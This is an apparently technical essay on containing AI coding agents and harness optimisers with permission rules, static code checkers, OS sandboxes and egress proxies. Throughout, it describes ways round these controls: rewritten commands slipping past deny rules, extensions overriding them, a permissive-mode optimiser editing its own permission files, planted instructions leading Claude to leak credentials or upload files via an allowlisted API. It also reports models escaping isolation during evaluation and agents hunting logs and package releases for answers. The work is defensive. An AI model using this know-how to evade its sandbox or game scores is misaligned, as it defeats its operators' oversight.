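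Claude Code's sandbox has nearly the opposite coverage. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits on shell commands and every program they start. A University of Vermont guide notes that those limits do not apply to the built-in reading tool. An operator who configures only the sandbox or only the permission rules therefore leaves one route to the same file open. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code also adds the paths from its permission rules to the sandbox's limits, so one deny rule can cover both routes.

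Copilot CLI's documentation includes an example of a restricted session with five tools, in which the agent may run every Git command except `git push`. The agent can still download from remote servers with the other Git commands, although GitHub describes it as unable to reach the internet. This matters in an optimisation loop, because the repository the agent can download may contain the published fix for its task.

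Some rules look correct but have no effect. Claude Code accepts a rule that denies the writing tool access to a folder, but it checks file permissions only against rules for reading and editing, so the rule never matches. A path that starts with a single slash refers to different locations in a permission rule and a sandbox setting. OpenAI's Codex lets operators attach examples of commands that a rule should and should not match, and checks them when it loads the rule. In any of these systems, anyone setting up a loop can also test the rules by hand by trying a few forbidden calls before the first round.

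In Claude Code, a mod, which is a type of installed extension, can approve a call that a deny rule refuses, unless the machine has centrally managed settings or the user has logged in through a team or enterprise account. Many automated loops run on an API key, which does not count as such a login. Operators of these loops should therefore use managed settings and treat the list of installed extensions as part of the rules.

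### Where text matching fails

Most command rules match the text of a command, but differently written commands can do the same thing. The options may be in another order, a script may start the program, or a different program may have the same effect. Anthropic therefore warns that a deny or ask rule for shell commands covers the usual form of a command and is not a security boundary around the program.

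This weakness does more harm in a denylist than in an allowlist. If a permitted command takes an unexpected form and fails to match its allow rule, the harness asks for approval or refuses, and the agent loses some time. A forbidden command that slips past its deny rule in the same way may run. Claude Code accounts for this difference when a command begins by setting environment variables. It ignores all of these settings when checking deny rules, but only those known to be safe when checking allow rules.

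Codex splits a plain chain of commands and judges each part, but treats a script with more advanced syntax as a single command. OpenAI presents this as the conservative choice. That is true for allow rules, since an unsplit script will not match a rule that allows one of its parts, but a rule that forbids one of those parts may also fail to match. Claude Code applies its deny and ask rules to commands nested inside a larger script, which is safer but still depends on recognising those commands.

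An allow rule can also permit too much. Some programs start other programs, so a rule that allows one of these launchers also allows whatever it starts. Anthropic advises operators to name both the launcher and the command it runs in the rule. Claude Code also warns at start-up about allow rules with a wildcard before the subcommand, the word that determines what the program does.

### Matching effects instead of names

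A tool's name can be as misleading as a command's text. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool called `write_file`, which is described as only writing text to a file but also sends usage statistics over the network. A harness that matches tool names would allow it for any task that involves writing files, including work on private code.

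One system analyses each tool's source code, without running it, to classify the tool by its effects. For `write_file`, the analysis finds calls to the standard functions for writing files and for sending data over a network. It records both effects in a short summary, which the agent's harness compares with its policy before each call. If the policy forbids network traffic while sensitive data is present, the harness refuses `write_file`, regardless of the tool's description.

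Analysing a tool's code alone would lead to too many refusals. The analysis can establish that the tool writes files, but the path arrives only with the call, so the analysis has to treat the tool as if it could write anywhere. Adam and colleagues therefore ask tool developers to wrap each such operation in its own small sandbox. The harness sends a policy with every call, such as one restricting writes to the workspace, and the wrapper checks the actual path against it. A second analysis verifies that every such operation has a wrapper and that the tool's code cannot alter the policy before it reaches the wrapper.

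The evaluation compared four set-ups on three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. In one scenario, the agent copies a settings file into a project and publishes the project on GitHub. In the harmful version, the file contains an API key. With no protection, all six calls went through, so only the three harmless cases had the right outcome. A single sandbox with fixed rules also got three right, as it blocked one legitimate write and missed two leaks. Analysis without the wrappers got five right, and the full system got all six.

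These results are preliminary, as Adam and colleagues acknowledge. They designed the six cases themselves and replayed saved sessions instead of running live agents. They also assumed that a correct policy was available for every call, but getting one is much of the problem in practice. A person or program has to notice that the settings file contains a key before the policy can forbid sending it.

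The shell is again the difficulty for coding agents, because the prototype cannot analyse the commands a shell receives. It instead runs them in a container-like layer that checks their file changes at the end and filters their network traffic. The prototype analyses only tools written in Rust, and Adam and colleagues expect more false refusals in Python and JavaScript, which are common choices for agent tools. Classification by effect is therefore most useful for tools from outside suppliers, where an operator has a name and a description but little idea of what the code does.

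### Deriving the rules from the task

Rules that suit every task have to be broad, so *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a new set for each task. Like CapScope, it has a model predict what the task will need before the agent reads anything that could contain planted instructions. In ClawGuard, the agent's own model lists the files, sites and commands using only the user's request, and the user can correct the list before it takes effect. Fixed base rules override the model's proposals and forbid actions such as reading stored credentials or changing the agent's own configuration.

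ClawGuard then checks each call much as the function above does. It refuses calls that include anything on a denylist and asks the user about anything on neither the denylist nor the allowlist. If the user doesn't answer within a set time, it treats the request as refused. It also asks the user about commands that appear to disguise their content, which addresses some of the weaknesses of text matching.

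Zhao and colleagues tested it against prompt injection with five models in OpenClaw, an agent framework. They refused every call that needed approval, as would happen in an unattended loop. The table gives the share of attacks that failed, averaged over the five models, for the three benchmarks on which unprotected agents did worst. Task Shield is an earlier defence that checks at each step whether an action serves the user's request.

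| Benchmark | Location of the planted instructions | No added defence | Task Shield | ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillInject | Skill files | 56.7% | 69.5% | 86.7% |
| MCPTox | MCP tools | 62.1% | 80.0% | 89.5% |
| MCPSecurityBench | MCP tools | 75.9% | 89.1% | 94.2% |

The gain is large and appears with every model that had room to improve. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the weakest of the five, ClawGuard cut the success rate of attacks through skill files from 60.7 to 13.1 per cent. On three further benchmarks, which plant instructions in web pages and local content, the unprotected agents already stopped at least 92.8 per cent of attacks. Zhao and colleagues claim that ClawGuard stopped every attack on these benchmarks, but their table shows two models at 99.1 and 99.8 per cent on one of them. GPT-5.4 was both one of the models under test and the judge of whether each attack had succeeded,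 so small differences deserve little weight. Zhao and colleagues report that the agents remained as useful on ordinary tasks.

The results do not carry over directly to agents that pursue a score. ClawGuard assumes that the model acts in the user's interest when it writes the rules, and that problems arise later, in a tool's output. In an optimisation loop, the candidate's own model would draft the list of what the candidate may access. If earlier rounds have rewarded that model for looking up answers, it may put the relevant site on the list. Either the base rules would have to prevent this, or a separate model that the optimiser cannot change would have to draft the list.

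Task-derived rules help candidates more than they help the optimiser, because each task may involve a different repository and different packages. The optimiser does the same job in every round and needs the same few folders, so an operator can write its rules once by hand.

### Approval prompts

All these systems refer some calls to a person. In an ordinary session, this catches mistakes that no rule anticipated, provided that the person reads and understands the request. Adam and colleagues doubt that users will do either, because people tend to stop paying attention to frequent warnings (alert fatigue) and may not understand what a shell command will do. A lecture at the University of Texas at Austin likewise identifies the approval settings as where prompt fatigue arises and where developers can fix it.

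There is little evidence of habituation among users of coding agents. Adam and colleagues do not measure it. Anthropic reports that users approve 93 per cent of requests, but they might do so because they click without reading or because they read carefully and most requests are harmless. A test could distinguish these explanations by mixing harmful requests with harmless ones and counting how many people refuse the harmful ones. Either way, a person who approves nearly every request is a weak safeguard against a rare harmful one.

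Vendors have responded by asking for approval less often. Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without approval, since the sandbox limits the damage, and deny rules still apply. When a user approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, the harness normally saves an allow rule in the project's settings. It offers this option only if the prompt can show everything the new rule would permit. Codex may propose a rule when it asks for approval, and OpenAI advises users to review it carefully before accepting.

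Before running an agent in an unattended loop, an operator has to decide what happens to tool calls that would normally need someone's approval. Claude Code has one mode that refuses these calls and another that runs them without asking. Copilot CLI has options that allow everything. Anthropic and GitHub recommend the permissive settings only in isolated environments. Even there, Claude Code's permissive mode no longer asks before the agent writes to protected folders, including the one that holds the project's permission settings, so an optimiser in that mode could change the rules for later sessions.

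Refusing commands that no rule covers is the better default, but a candidate that cannot run a harmless command may fail a task it could have solved. A helpful refusal makes such failures less likely. OpenAI suggests attaching a reason and a permitted alternative to each forbidden command, which Codex may include in its rejection message. The harness enforces the restrictions, and the prompt can list them too so that the model wastes fewer calls on forbidden commands.

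Saved approvals can undermine this arrangement before the loop starts. Claude Code's saved rules apply to later sessions anywhere in the same repository, including its worktrees, the parallel working copies VeRO uses to test several versions at once. Codex saves its rules for the user's future runs. A developer who once approved a download command while watching the screen may therefore have approved it for every candidate in a loop that runs overnight. Running the loop under a separate user account, in a fresh copy of the repository and with rules written for the loop, avoids inheriting those approvals.

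## Checking the code an optimiser writes

Permission rules can confine a harness optimiser to its `candidate/` folder, but they don't restrict what the programs it writes there do. The loop runs each program as the next candidate, so the operator needs to examine the code first. Static checking examines the code without running it and takes a fraction of a second, so it is practical for a loop that produces a hundred candidates.

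### How a static check works

The checker first parses the program into a syntax tree. Each node stands for one piece of the program, such as an import, an assignment or a function call, and its children are the smaller pieces inside it. Python's *ast* module builds such trees for Python code. The checker then visits each node, compares the names it finds with a list of forbidden names, and rejects the program if any match.

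This five-line program counts the failures in a set of test results:

```
import json
def count_failures(text):
    results = json.loads(text)
    failed = [r for r in results if not r["passed"]]
    return len(failed)
```

Suppose the list forbids importing `os`, calling `open` and using any attribute named `system`. Line 1 imports `json`, which is not on the list. Line 2 defines a function, so the checker moves on to the function's children. Line 3 calls `loads`, an attribute of `json`, and neither name is on the list. Line 4 has no imports, calls or attributes. Line 5 calls `len`, which is not on the list either. The checker has visited the whole tree and found no match, so the loop may run the program. If line 3 had called `open`, the checker would have rejected the program before any of it ran.

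Searching the program's text would be simpler but cruder, because it would also reject a program with the word "open" in a comment, which the parser would ignore. A checker that uses the parser can still miss code. Python's standard tool for visiting trees skips the children of any node the programmer has written a special rule for, unless that rule tells it to continue. If the rule for function definitions omits that instruction, the checker will miss everything inside functions, including all three working lines of the example.

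The same technique can catch ordinary defects. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes 29 static checks used in a search over model-written control programs. Only six concern security, and others look for missing return values or divisions that could fail.

### A denylist for candidates

*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) describes a harness optimiser that extends the Meta-Harness loop. Claude Code again writes the candidates, and a static checker called AST-GUARD examines each one before it runs. The checker has separate denylists for imports, calls and attributes. The table groups the published entries by the effect each ban prevents. Some modules appear more than once because they can have several of these effects.

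| Effect | Banned imports | Banned calls | Banned attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run commands | `os`, `subprocess`, `asyncio` | | `system`, `popen`, `Popen`, `check_output`, `communicate` |
| Reach the network | `socket`, `requests`, `urllib`, `http`, `asyncio` | | `urlopen` |
| Write files | `os`, `shutil`, `tempfile`, `pathlib` | `open` | |
| Delete files | `os`, `shutil`, `pathlib` | | `rmtree` |
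| Find or read files | `os`, `glob`, `pathlib` | `open` | `listdir` |
| Load or select code at run time | `importlib`, `ctypes` | `exec`, `eval`, `compile`, `__import__`, `getattr`, `setattr`, `delattr`, `globals`, `locals` | |
| Interfere with the running process | `sys`, `signal`, `threading` | `input`, `breakpoint`, `exit` | |

Most of the banned calls are harmless by themselves. `getattr`, for example, looks up an attribute whose name may be stored in a variable. The checker cannot compare a name with its list if the name is known only when the program runs, so it rejects every call to `getattr`.

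The checker's strictness depends on the type of task. For coding and database queries, the "strict" level adds a short allowlist of imports. The "light" level, for tasks such as text classification, uses the standard bans with a longer allowlist. For mathematics, the "minimal" level permits `eval` and `compile` so that candidates can process formulas. This weakens the check considerably, because `eval` runs text as code, and that text may not exist when the checker examines the program.

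Candidates that pass run in a sandbox with limits of 30 seconds per call, 300 seconds in total, 100,000 tokens and 200 model calls. They start in `/tmp` with an almost empty environment, so they inherit no keys from it. Mukherjee and Tanjim claim that AST-GUARD and the sandbox together prevent file and network operations during the search. None of the sandbox limits they list would by itself block a network connection or stop a program from opening a file outside `/tmp`, so AST-GUARD appears to do most of the blocking.

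The static check is one of four gates. After it, a mock run loads the candidate and tries it on three dummy examples with a fake model that returns fixed answers. This catches about 90 per cent of malformed candidates in under a second. The loop then scores the remaining candidates on 50 examples and drops any whose joint reward, which combines accuracy, safety and token cost, is more than a small margin below the best so far. Of roughly 100 proposals per domain, about 30 pass all four gates and reach the acceptance step, where they must beat the current best. Mukherjee and Tanjim don't report how many fail at each gate. The other 70 may be mostly broken or inaccurate programs, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the optimiser writes forbidden code.

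There is clearer evidence that the denylist can make a search fail. When Mukherjee and Tanjim tried other models as the optimiser in three domains, GPT-5.4 wrote candidates that called `getattr`. AST-GUARD rejected them, and in mathematics and coding the search fell back to the starting harness, with a joint score of about zero. Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1 completed all their searches. MoMHa's standard instructions list the banned names, so this looks like another case of a capable model ignoring a written rule, though here a check enforced it. `getattr` is common in ordinary Python, and nothing suggests that GPT-5.4 was trying to do harm.

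MoMHa logs a rejected candidate and carries on. *SpatialClaw* (2026), a system in which an agent writes code to answer questions about space, sends the error message back so that the agent can revise its code in the same step. Such feedback might have rescued GPT-5.4's searches. But detailed feedback also helps an optimiser learn what the checker misses, so it best suits a check meant to catch mistakes.

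MoMHa's structural safety score repeats the kinds of test that AST-GUARD has already applied, so every candidate that passes AST-GUARD gets 1.00, and this perfect score is not evidence that the candidates are contained. A version of the loop that rewarded only accuracy averaged 0.62 over seven domains, including zeros in two domains where its programs failed to parse, which makes them useless rather than dangerous. The paper's separate behavioural safety score measures whether a harness refuses unsafe user requests while still helping with harmless ones, not what the harness's code can access.

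AST-GUARD also does not restrict the optimiser, Claude Code. Claude Code can read the earlier candidates, their scores and traces, and the search examples, and it opens a median of 82 files per round. AST-GUARD checks only the finished candidate, so it would not detect a command that Claude Code ran with its own tools. Mukherjee and Tanjim state that the optimiser never reads traces from the test set, but the code checks and sandbox limits they describe all apply to the candidates. Claude Code would need its own permission rules and sandbox to block access to those traces.

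### An allowlist for the optimiser

*SPEAR* (Lu, Feng and colleagues at LinkedIn, 2026) instead checks the code that the optimiser runs for itself and uses an allowlist of modules. SPEAR rewrites prompts, mainly for models that judge the output of other models. Its optimiser is an agent with four tools, which score the current prompt, replace it, end the search, or run Python on a table of results. With the Python tool, the agent can write its own analysis, for example to find which labels a judge confuses most often.

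The optimiser's code may import only pandas and numpy, which handle tables and numbers, and six standard modules for tasks such as text matching and statistics. The sandbox removes network and shell functions, along with `eval` and `exec`. It permits file access only to a read-only view of the results and a scratch folder where the optimiser keeps notes during the run. Each call may use up to 60 seconds and 512 MB of memory.

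SPEAR also limits what the code can read and change. The code can read the current prompt but cannot replace it, because changes have to go through the separate tool. SPEAR uses validation examples to decide whether a new prompt is better. The code can read their correct labels and the judge's answers but not their input text, so the optimiser cannot copy that text into the prompt.

The optimiser's code still has one channel out of the sandbox, a helper function that calls another language model. The code can use this function to send text to whoever hosts that model. This is much narrower than open network access, but a secret in the results table could leak this way.

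Lu and colleagues' design assumes a trusted optimiser working on trusted internal data, and they describe its process isolation as advisory. In their words, the sandbox is not adversarial-grade, and allowlists based on syntax trees are "known-leaky". They saw no escape attempts in more than 200 logged runs, but they present this as operating experience rather than a security test. They recommend stronger isolation, such as a container, for data that users supply.

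An allowlist of modules permits everything inside each module. For example, pandas includes methods that save a table to a file, so *SpatialClaw* follows its tree check with a text search for such methods. An operator who allows a large library has to know what the library can do.

### The price of removing Python

The simplest way to avoid these risks would be to deny the optimiser any code execution. Lu and colleagues tested what that would cost. They measured the results in Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters that corrects for chance:

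$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose human experts mark 78 per cent of answers as correct. A judge that marks every answer as correct agrees with them 78 per cent of the time, but it would agree that often by chance, so its kappa is 0.

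The table shows two of the five tasks in the experiment. In "tool-missing", the judge decides whether an assistant used the right search tools, with five possible labels. In "job location", it decides whether a recruiting assistant extracted the location correctly. The first three rows each report a single run.

| What the optimiser had | Tool-missing (κ) | Job location (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Full SPEAR | 1.000 | 0.407 |
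| No Python tool | 0.206 | 0.059 |
| No Python tool, but the full training results as text | 0.222 | 0.311 |
| Two fixed analysis tools instead of Python | 0.226 | 0.276 |

Removing Python lowered the score by about 0.79 on tool-missing and 0.35 on job location. The loss on tool-missing is too large to be luck. The perfect score with Python came from about 50 examples and was probably lucky, but other SPEAR runs on the task scored between 0.86 and 0.98, and even against the lowest of these the loss would be about 0.65. The job-location result is less certain because the 95 per cent confidence intervals with and without Python overlap slightly and scores vary considerably between runs. On the other three tasks, the loss was only 0.05 to 0.08 in accuracy or F1, another measure of correct classification.

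The two fixed tools are narrow replacements of the kind an operator might offer. One tabulated which labels the judge confused, and the other calculated scores for groups of examples. They recovered almost nothing on tool-missing. Lu and colleagues draw the same conclusion for job location, because the result with the fixed tools was close to that of a rival optimiser with no code execution. But it was also well above SPEAR's single run without Python, so the tools may have recovered part of the loss. Full SPEAR averaged 0.483 over seven runs on job location.

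Supplying the results as text recovered the whole loss on a logic puzzle where the main problem was the format of the answers, but hardly any on tool-missing, which required counting errors across many rows. An operator can therefore try text first and keep Python for problems that need this sort of aggregation. A prompt optimiser doesn't need a shell to aggregate results, since SPEAR does all its analysis on one table.

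### A smaller language

A third design restricts the programming language. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about medicines by writing short programs to query databases. Like an optimiser, the system has to run code that a model has just written.

DrugClaw's programs use a reduced form of Python. Its checker rejects any program with a `while` loop, a class definition or one of seven other kinds of syntax. Programs may import only `json`, `math`, `re` and `statistics`, and they may call only a short list of built-in functions. While the program runs, a proxy stands between it and the database tool and blocks access to Python's internal attributes. A time limit stops programs that run too long. If any of these checks fails, the system makes a standard database query instead.

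The checker rejected fewer than 1 per cent of programs, so the small language was rarely a problem for DrugClaw's short queries. A harness needs more language features. MoMHa, for example, requires every candidate to define a class named `Harness`, so DrugClaw's checker would reject every MoMHa candidate.

| | AST-GUARD | SPEAR | DrugClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code it checks | Candidate harnesses | The optimiser's analysis code | Short database queries |
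| Imports | Denylist, plus a tight allowlist for strict domains | Eight permitted modules | Four permitted modules |
| Built-in functions | Denylist | Denylist | Allowlist |
| Banned syntax | None listed | None listed | Nine kinds, including `while` loops and classes |

An allowlist is safer than a denylist for imports, as it is for shell commands. AST-GUARD's denylist permits any module that isn't on it, including one that an operator installs later. DrugClaw's list of banned syntax is also a denylist and has the same weakness. Python's documentation warns that the syntax may change with each release, so a new kind of node could pass until someone updates the list.

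### What a static check cannot settle

Even a complete list of names would not fully show how a program behaves, because that also depends on its input. The five-line example returns a number if every test result has a "passed" entry and stops with an error otherwise, but its syntax tree is the same in both cases. A harness has many more such dependencies. For example, it may choose which function to call next based on the model's answer, which is not in the syntax tree.

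No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever take a forbidden action. Suppose one could. If a forbidden action were added after the last line of a program *P* that contains none, the new program would take that action only if *P* finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any such *P* finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do. A time limit makes the question answerable, but in general only by running the program on its actual input, which a static check is meant to avoid.

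Every practical checker therefore has to reject some harmless programs, accept some harmful ones, or both. AST-GUARD's ban on `getattr`, for example, rejects some harmless programs. More elaborate checkers make fewer errors by following data from one function to another. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) lists CodeQL as one of these, but reports that its results on model-written code often differ from experts' judgements. The paper also states that simple pattern rules cannot detect weaknesses that depend on run-time behaviour.

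Some systems continue checking while the program runs. *STELP* (2026) rewrites an approved program into a safer form before execution. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, offers an executor that walks through the program's syntax tree, carries out each operation itself and refuses any import the user has not authorised. This executor can also apply its rules to values created while the program runs. But Hugging Face's *Python code executors* warns that it "is not a security sandbox" and directs users with untrusted code to a remote executor.

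Static checks are still useful in an optimisation loop because they catch careless code before it runs, and rejecting a candidate this way takes almost no compute compared with a full evaluation. They should not be the only safeguard stopping a candidate from reaching the network. *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (2025), which gives advice on agents that write their own tools, pairs an allowlist of modules with a container that has no network connection.

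## Limits enforced by the operating system

A container with no network connection keeps a program offline even if a static check missed the line that tries to connect. This works because programs must open files and connections through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can reject them. The program's language, its author and the wording of the command that started it make no difference.

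A sandboxed process also passes its restrictions to any process it starts, and the new process cannot lift them. A harness can therefore apply the limits once, just before it runs the agent's command, and they will cover the test runner, the tests and anything the tests start. Permission rules in the harness, by contrast, apply only to the command itself. Anthropic notes that the sandbox boundary holds even if a permitted command does more than its name suggests.

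Inherited restrictions don't apply to services already running outside the sandbox. A sandboxed program may be able to send requests to such a service, which carries them out with its own permissions. Docker, a widely used program for running containers, takes such requests on the host. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command with access to Docker's control channel effectively has access to the host. An operator therefore has to decide which services the agent can reach, as well as which files.

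### One command in a sandbox

Suppose a candidate asks to run `pytest` in the folder `/work/repo` on a Linux machine. The harness starts bubblewrap, a small program that sets up restrictions and then runs pytest under them.

Bubblewrap builds a new view of the file system from a list of folders. Here the list contains the repository, which is writable, and read-only copies of Python and the system libraries. The scoring script is in `/work/scoring`, which is not on the list, so a test that tries to open the script gets the same error as for a file that doesn't exist.

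The command also gets its own process space. The tests can see and stop only the processes inside the sandbox, so they cannot interfere with the program that will score them.

A Linux feature called seccomp checks the number of each system call against a list and refuses calls that ordinary programs rarely need, such as those that load new code into the kernel. Docker's default seccomp filter blocks about 44 calls, according to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*.

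The sandbox has its own network stack with no route to the outside, so direct connections fail. The only exit is a local channel to a proxy on the host. If a test tries to download a package, the proxy checks the requested site against an allowlist and connects only if the site is listed.

### What a sandbox still shares with the host

On macOS, the built-in Seatbelt system does a similar job to bubblewrap without building a separate view of the file system. The operator supplies a profile of permitted operations, and the kernel checks file and network operations against it. Containers use the same Linux features as bubblewrap but have their own packaged file system. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel. gVisor falls between containers and microVMs because it handles most of a container's system calls itself and passes few to the host's kernel.

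| Mechanism | What it isolates | What it still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| bubblewrap (Linux) | The command's view of files, processes and the network | The kernel, and every folder on the operator's list |
| Seatbelt (macOS) | Access to files and the network, by profile | The kernel, the file tree and the process table |
| Container | File tree, process tree and network stack | The kernel, and any folders the operator mounts |
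| Container with gVisor | The same, plus most system calls | A small part of the kernel, and mounted folders |
| MicroVM | The whole operating system, including its kernel | The physical machine, the software that runs the virtual machine, and mounted folders |

Sharing a kernel is risky even with well-behaved agents. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the platform on which DeepSeek trains and evaluates its agents. One agent ran a text search over the entire file tree, which triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Such a crash stops every container on that kernel. DSec therefore runs its containers inside virtual machines, so that the virtual machine's kernel crashes instead of the host's.

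Stronger isolation reduces capacity or speed. DSec has run at least 3,200 containers on one machine, but only 800 microVMs. MicroVMs start fairly quickly, since Firecracker, the software DSec uses for them, can boot one in under 125 milliseconds. gVisor barely slows pure computation, but Anthropic reports that programs that constantly open and close files run 10 to 200 times slower. Some test suites do this, so an operator should time one before choosing gVisor for a loop with thousands of runs.

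A virtual machine starts with a fixed amount of memory and disk space, but the other mechanisms in the table limit neither by default. In another DSec incident, an agent ran a command that prints text endlessly, and the platform's log of its output grew to tens of gigabytes. Containers can have limits on memory, processor time and the number of processes, but logs kept outside the container need a separate limit.

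Isolation also hides the agent's activity from monitoring. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that companies that tried Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the agent's virtual machine. An optimisation loop has the same problem with its traces if the candidate is a complete harness, because the candidate runs inside the sandbox and could alter any trace it writes there. A proxy outside the sandbox can keep a separate record of the candidate's requests to the model.

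### Writing without deleting

On Unix systems such as Linux and macOS, a directory is a list of names that point to files. Deleting a file removes its name from that list, so permission to delete depends on the directory, not the file. An agent with write access to a directory can normally delete a file in it even if it has no permission to read that file. Without write access to the directory, the agent cannot delete even the files it is allowed to edit.

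A simple way to let an agent edit files but not delete them is to remove its write permission on the directory while keeping it on the files. However, this also prevents the agent from creating or renaming files there. The sticky bit, a directory setting, is less restrictive because it lets the agent create files and delete its own, but not delete another user's. Both methods require the agent to run as an ordinary user, because an administrator account can override them.

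| Mechanism | Can it permit writing and refuse deletion? |
|---|---|
| Closed directory | Yes, for existing files, but the agent cannot create new ones |
| Sticky bit | Yes, for files that belong to another user |
| Read-only mount | No, it refuses both |
| Ordinary writable mount | No, it permits both |
| seccomp | Only for the whole sandbox, because the filter cannot read file paths |
| AppArmor (Linux) | Only for appending, because full write permission includes deletion |
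| Landlock (Linux) | Yes, with separate rights for each folder |
| Seatbelt (macOS) | Yes, with separate operations in the profile |

Products built on these mechanisms may offer less control than the mechanisms themselves. Claude Code's sandbox settings have a single write permission that also covers deletion. Claude Code asks before running a command that it recognises as removing the working directory or another critical folder, but Anthropic describes this as a permission gate, not a sandbox. By contrast, Cowork lets users share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion.

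A ban on deletion can disrupt routine work in a code repository. Git constantly creates and deletes small lock files, and many editors save a file by writing a new copy and renaming it over the old one. Renaming this way removes the old file, so the ban has to cover renaming too if it is to protect anything, and both operations then fail.

An overlay file system avoids the conflict for candidates by placing a writable layer on top of a read-only copy of the repository. The upper layer stores the candidate's changed files and records its deletions, while the originals remain underneath. The loop can then inspect the changes and keep or discard them. DSec builds its sandboxes this way, with a separate writable layer for each. Agents should never revise traces, so traces belong outside the sandbox or in append-only files.

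### Controlling egress

File limits alone don't prevent a leak if the agent can read something valuable and has an open network connection. Anthropic tested this in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine instructions but included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, the model had little reason to treat it as an attack. Anthropic concludes that only controls in the environment could have stopped the leak, by hiding the credentials or blocking the connection.

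The strictest egress control is to give the sandbox no network. This suits a candidate whose packages are already installed, provided that its harness runs outside the sandbox and only the commands run inside. When the harness is itself the candidate, it has to reach a model from inside the sandbox. Anthropic recommends a container with no network and a single local channel to a proxy on the host, which can forward only requests to the model.

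A domain allowlist permits more, and how much more depends on how the operator enforces it. A kernel filter checks addresses and port numbers, not site names, and many sites may share one address. A proxy can check the name, but by default Claude Code's proxy relies on the name the program supplies and does not decrypt traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach sites outside the list. An operator who needs a stronger guarantee can use a proxy that decrypts the traffic, which can distinguish a download from an upload, or permit one repository on a site and block the rest. This proxy requires an extra certificate inside the sandbox, which some programs reject. It also handles all the traffic in plain text, so its logs need as much protection as the traces.

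Many operators direct traffic to a proxy with environment variables such as `HTTP_PROXY`, but programs don't have to use them. Most common tools do, including pip and Git, while the standard download function in Node.js ignores them by default. The agent can also change the variables in its own shell. The sandbox therefore enforces use of the proxy only if it has no other route to the internet. A program that ignores the variables then gets an error instead of connecting without the proxy.

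Allowing an agent to reach a service also lets it use everything that service can do. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own API, which the product needs in order to work, but the API also accepts file uploads from any account. An outside researcher showed that instructions planted in a user's folder could make Claude upload the user's files to someone else's Anthropic account. The proxy approved the traffic because the destination was on the list. Anthropic now describes an allowlist as a grant of capabilities, and its new proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. The new proxy also blocks requests that would make the API fetch web pages for the agent.

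In an optimisation loop, a candidate may be allowed to call a model provider that offers web search. Unless the proxy filters that option out, the candidate can search the web even though its sandbox can reach only one address. A service that stores what it receives could also carry answers from one run to the next. The operator therefore has to examine what each allowed service can do and what network access that service has.

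Anthropic found that the isolation software it had taken from others, including gVisor and seccomp, held up well, while the allowlist proxy it had written itself failed. OpenAI had a more serious failure in July 2026. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models under internal cybersecurity evaluation reached outside systems despite controls designed to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI says it is responding with more isolated sandboxes and tighter restrictions on internet access. The plan in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also includes regular automated security testing.

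### A scale for enforcement strength

"Sandboxed" can describe anything from an environment variable to a virtual machine, so a scale of strength is useful. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* scores products from 0 to 4 on each of seven layers, including files, the network and credentials. The network examples in the table come from its scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*.

| Score | Level | Meaning | Example for the network |
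|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing enforces a limit | Open network |
| 1 | Cooperative | The process can ignore the limit | Proxy settings in environment variables |
| 2 | Software-enforced | A separate program enforces the limit | A decrypting proxy that receives all traffic by forced redirection |
| 3 | Kernel-enforced | The kernel enforces the limit, and the process cannot undo it | A kernel filter on addresses and ports |
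| 4 | Structural | What the process would need does not exist in the sandbox | No network device |

A microVM gets a 4 for isolating the agent from the host, but if it has an open network and contains real credentials, the agent can still send those credentials anywhere. georgebuilds says this set-up is the most common and gives a false sense of security.

The scale measures how hard a limit is to evade, not whether it is sensible, so a kernel filter that permits half the internet still scores 3. The scores are one developer's judgement, published as a first version pending community review. Under the scoring guide, scores based on documentation alone are preliminary. At least one score looks too generous. georgebuilds gives Claude Code a 3 for both files and the network, but under the guide an escape hatch limits a score to 1, and Claude Code has one in its default settings.

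### DSec's rules for each task

DeepSeek's platform applies kernel-level limits on a scale few others have described. One unit of about 160 machines starts some 3 million sandboxes a day. The training servers are on a separate network from the sandboxes, and every request between them must pass through a single entry service.

DSec controls access to files and sockets with AppArmor, a Linux security module that checks each process against a profile. The profiles apply even to an agent with administrator rights inside its sandbox. Huang and colleagues wanted this protection for the platform's own logs and communication channels because agents had searched them for leftover answers during training.

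DSec controls network access with eBPF, which lets an operator load small programs into the Linux kernel. Each sandbox has its own eBPF program, which rejects any traffic not covered by an allowlist of addresses, ports and protocols. The training system sets the rules for each task. One task might have access to PyPI, the main source of Python packages, but not to npm, the JavaScript equivalent. The rules can also change during a task, so an operator could allow downloads while the environment is set up and block them before the agent starts work.

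Rules of this kind don't control what an agent downloads from a permitted service. A filter that allows PyPI allows every release on it. Agents on DSec installed newer releases of packages to look for code that already did what the task asked for. To prevent this, the operator still needs a package mirror frozen at the right date.

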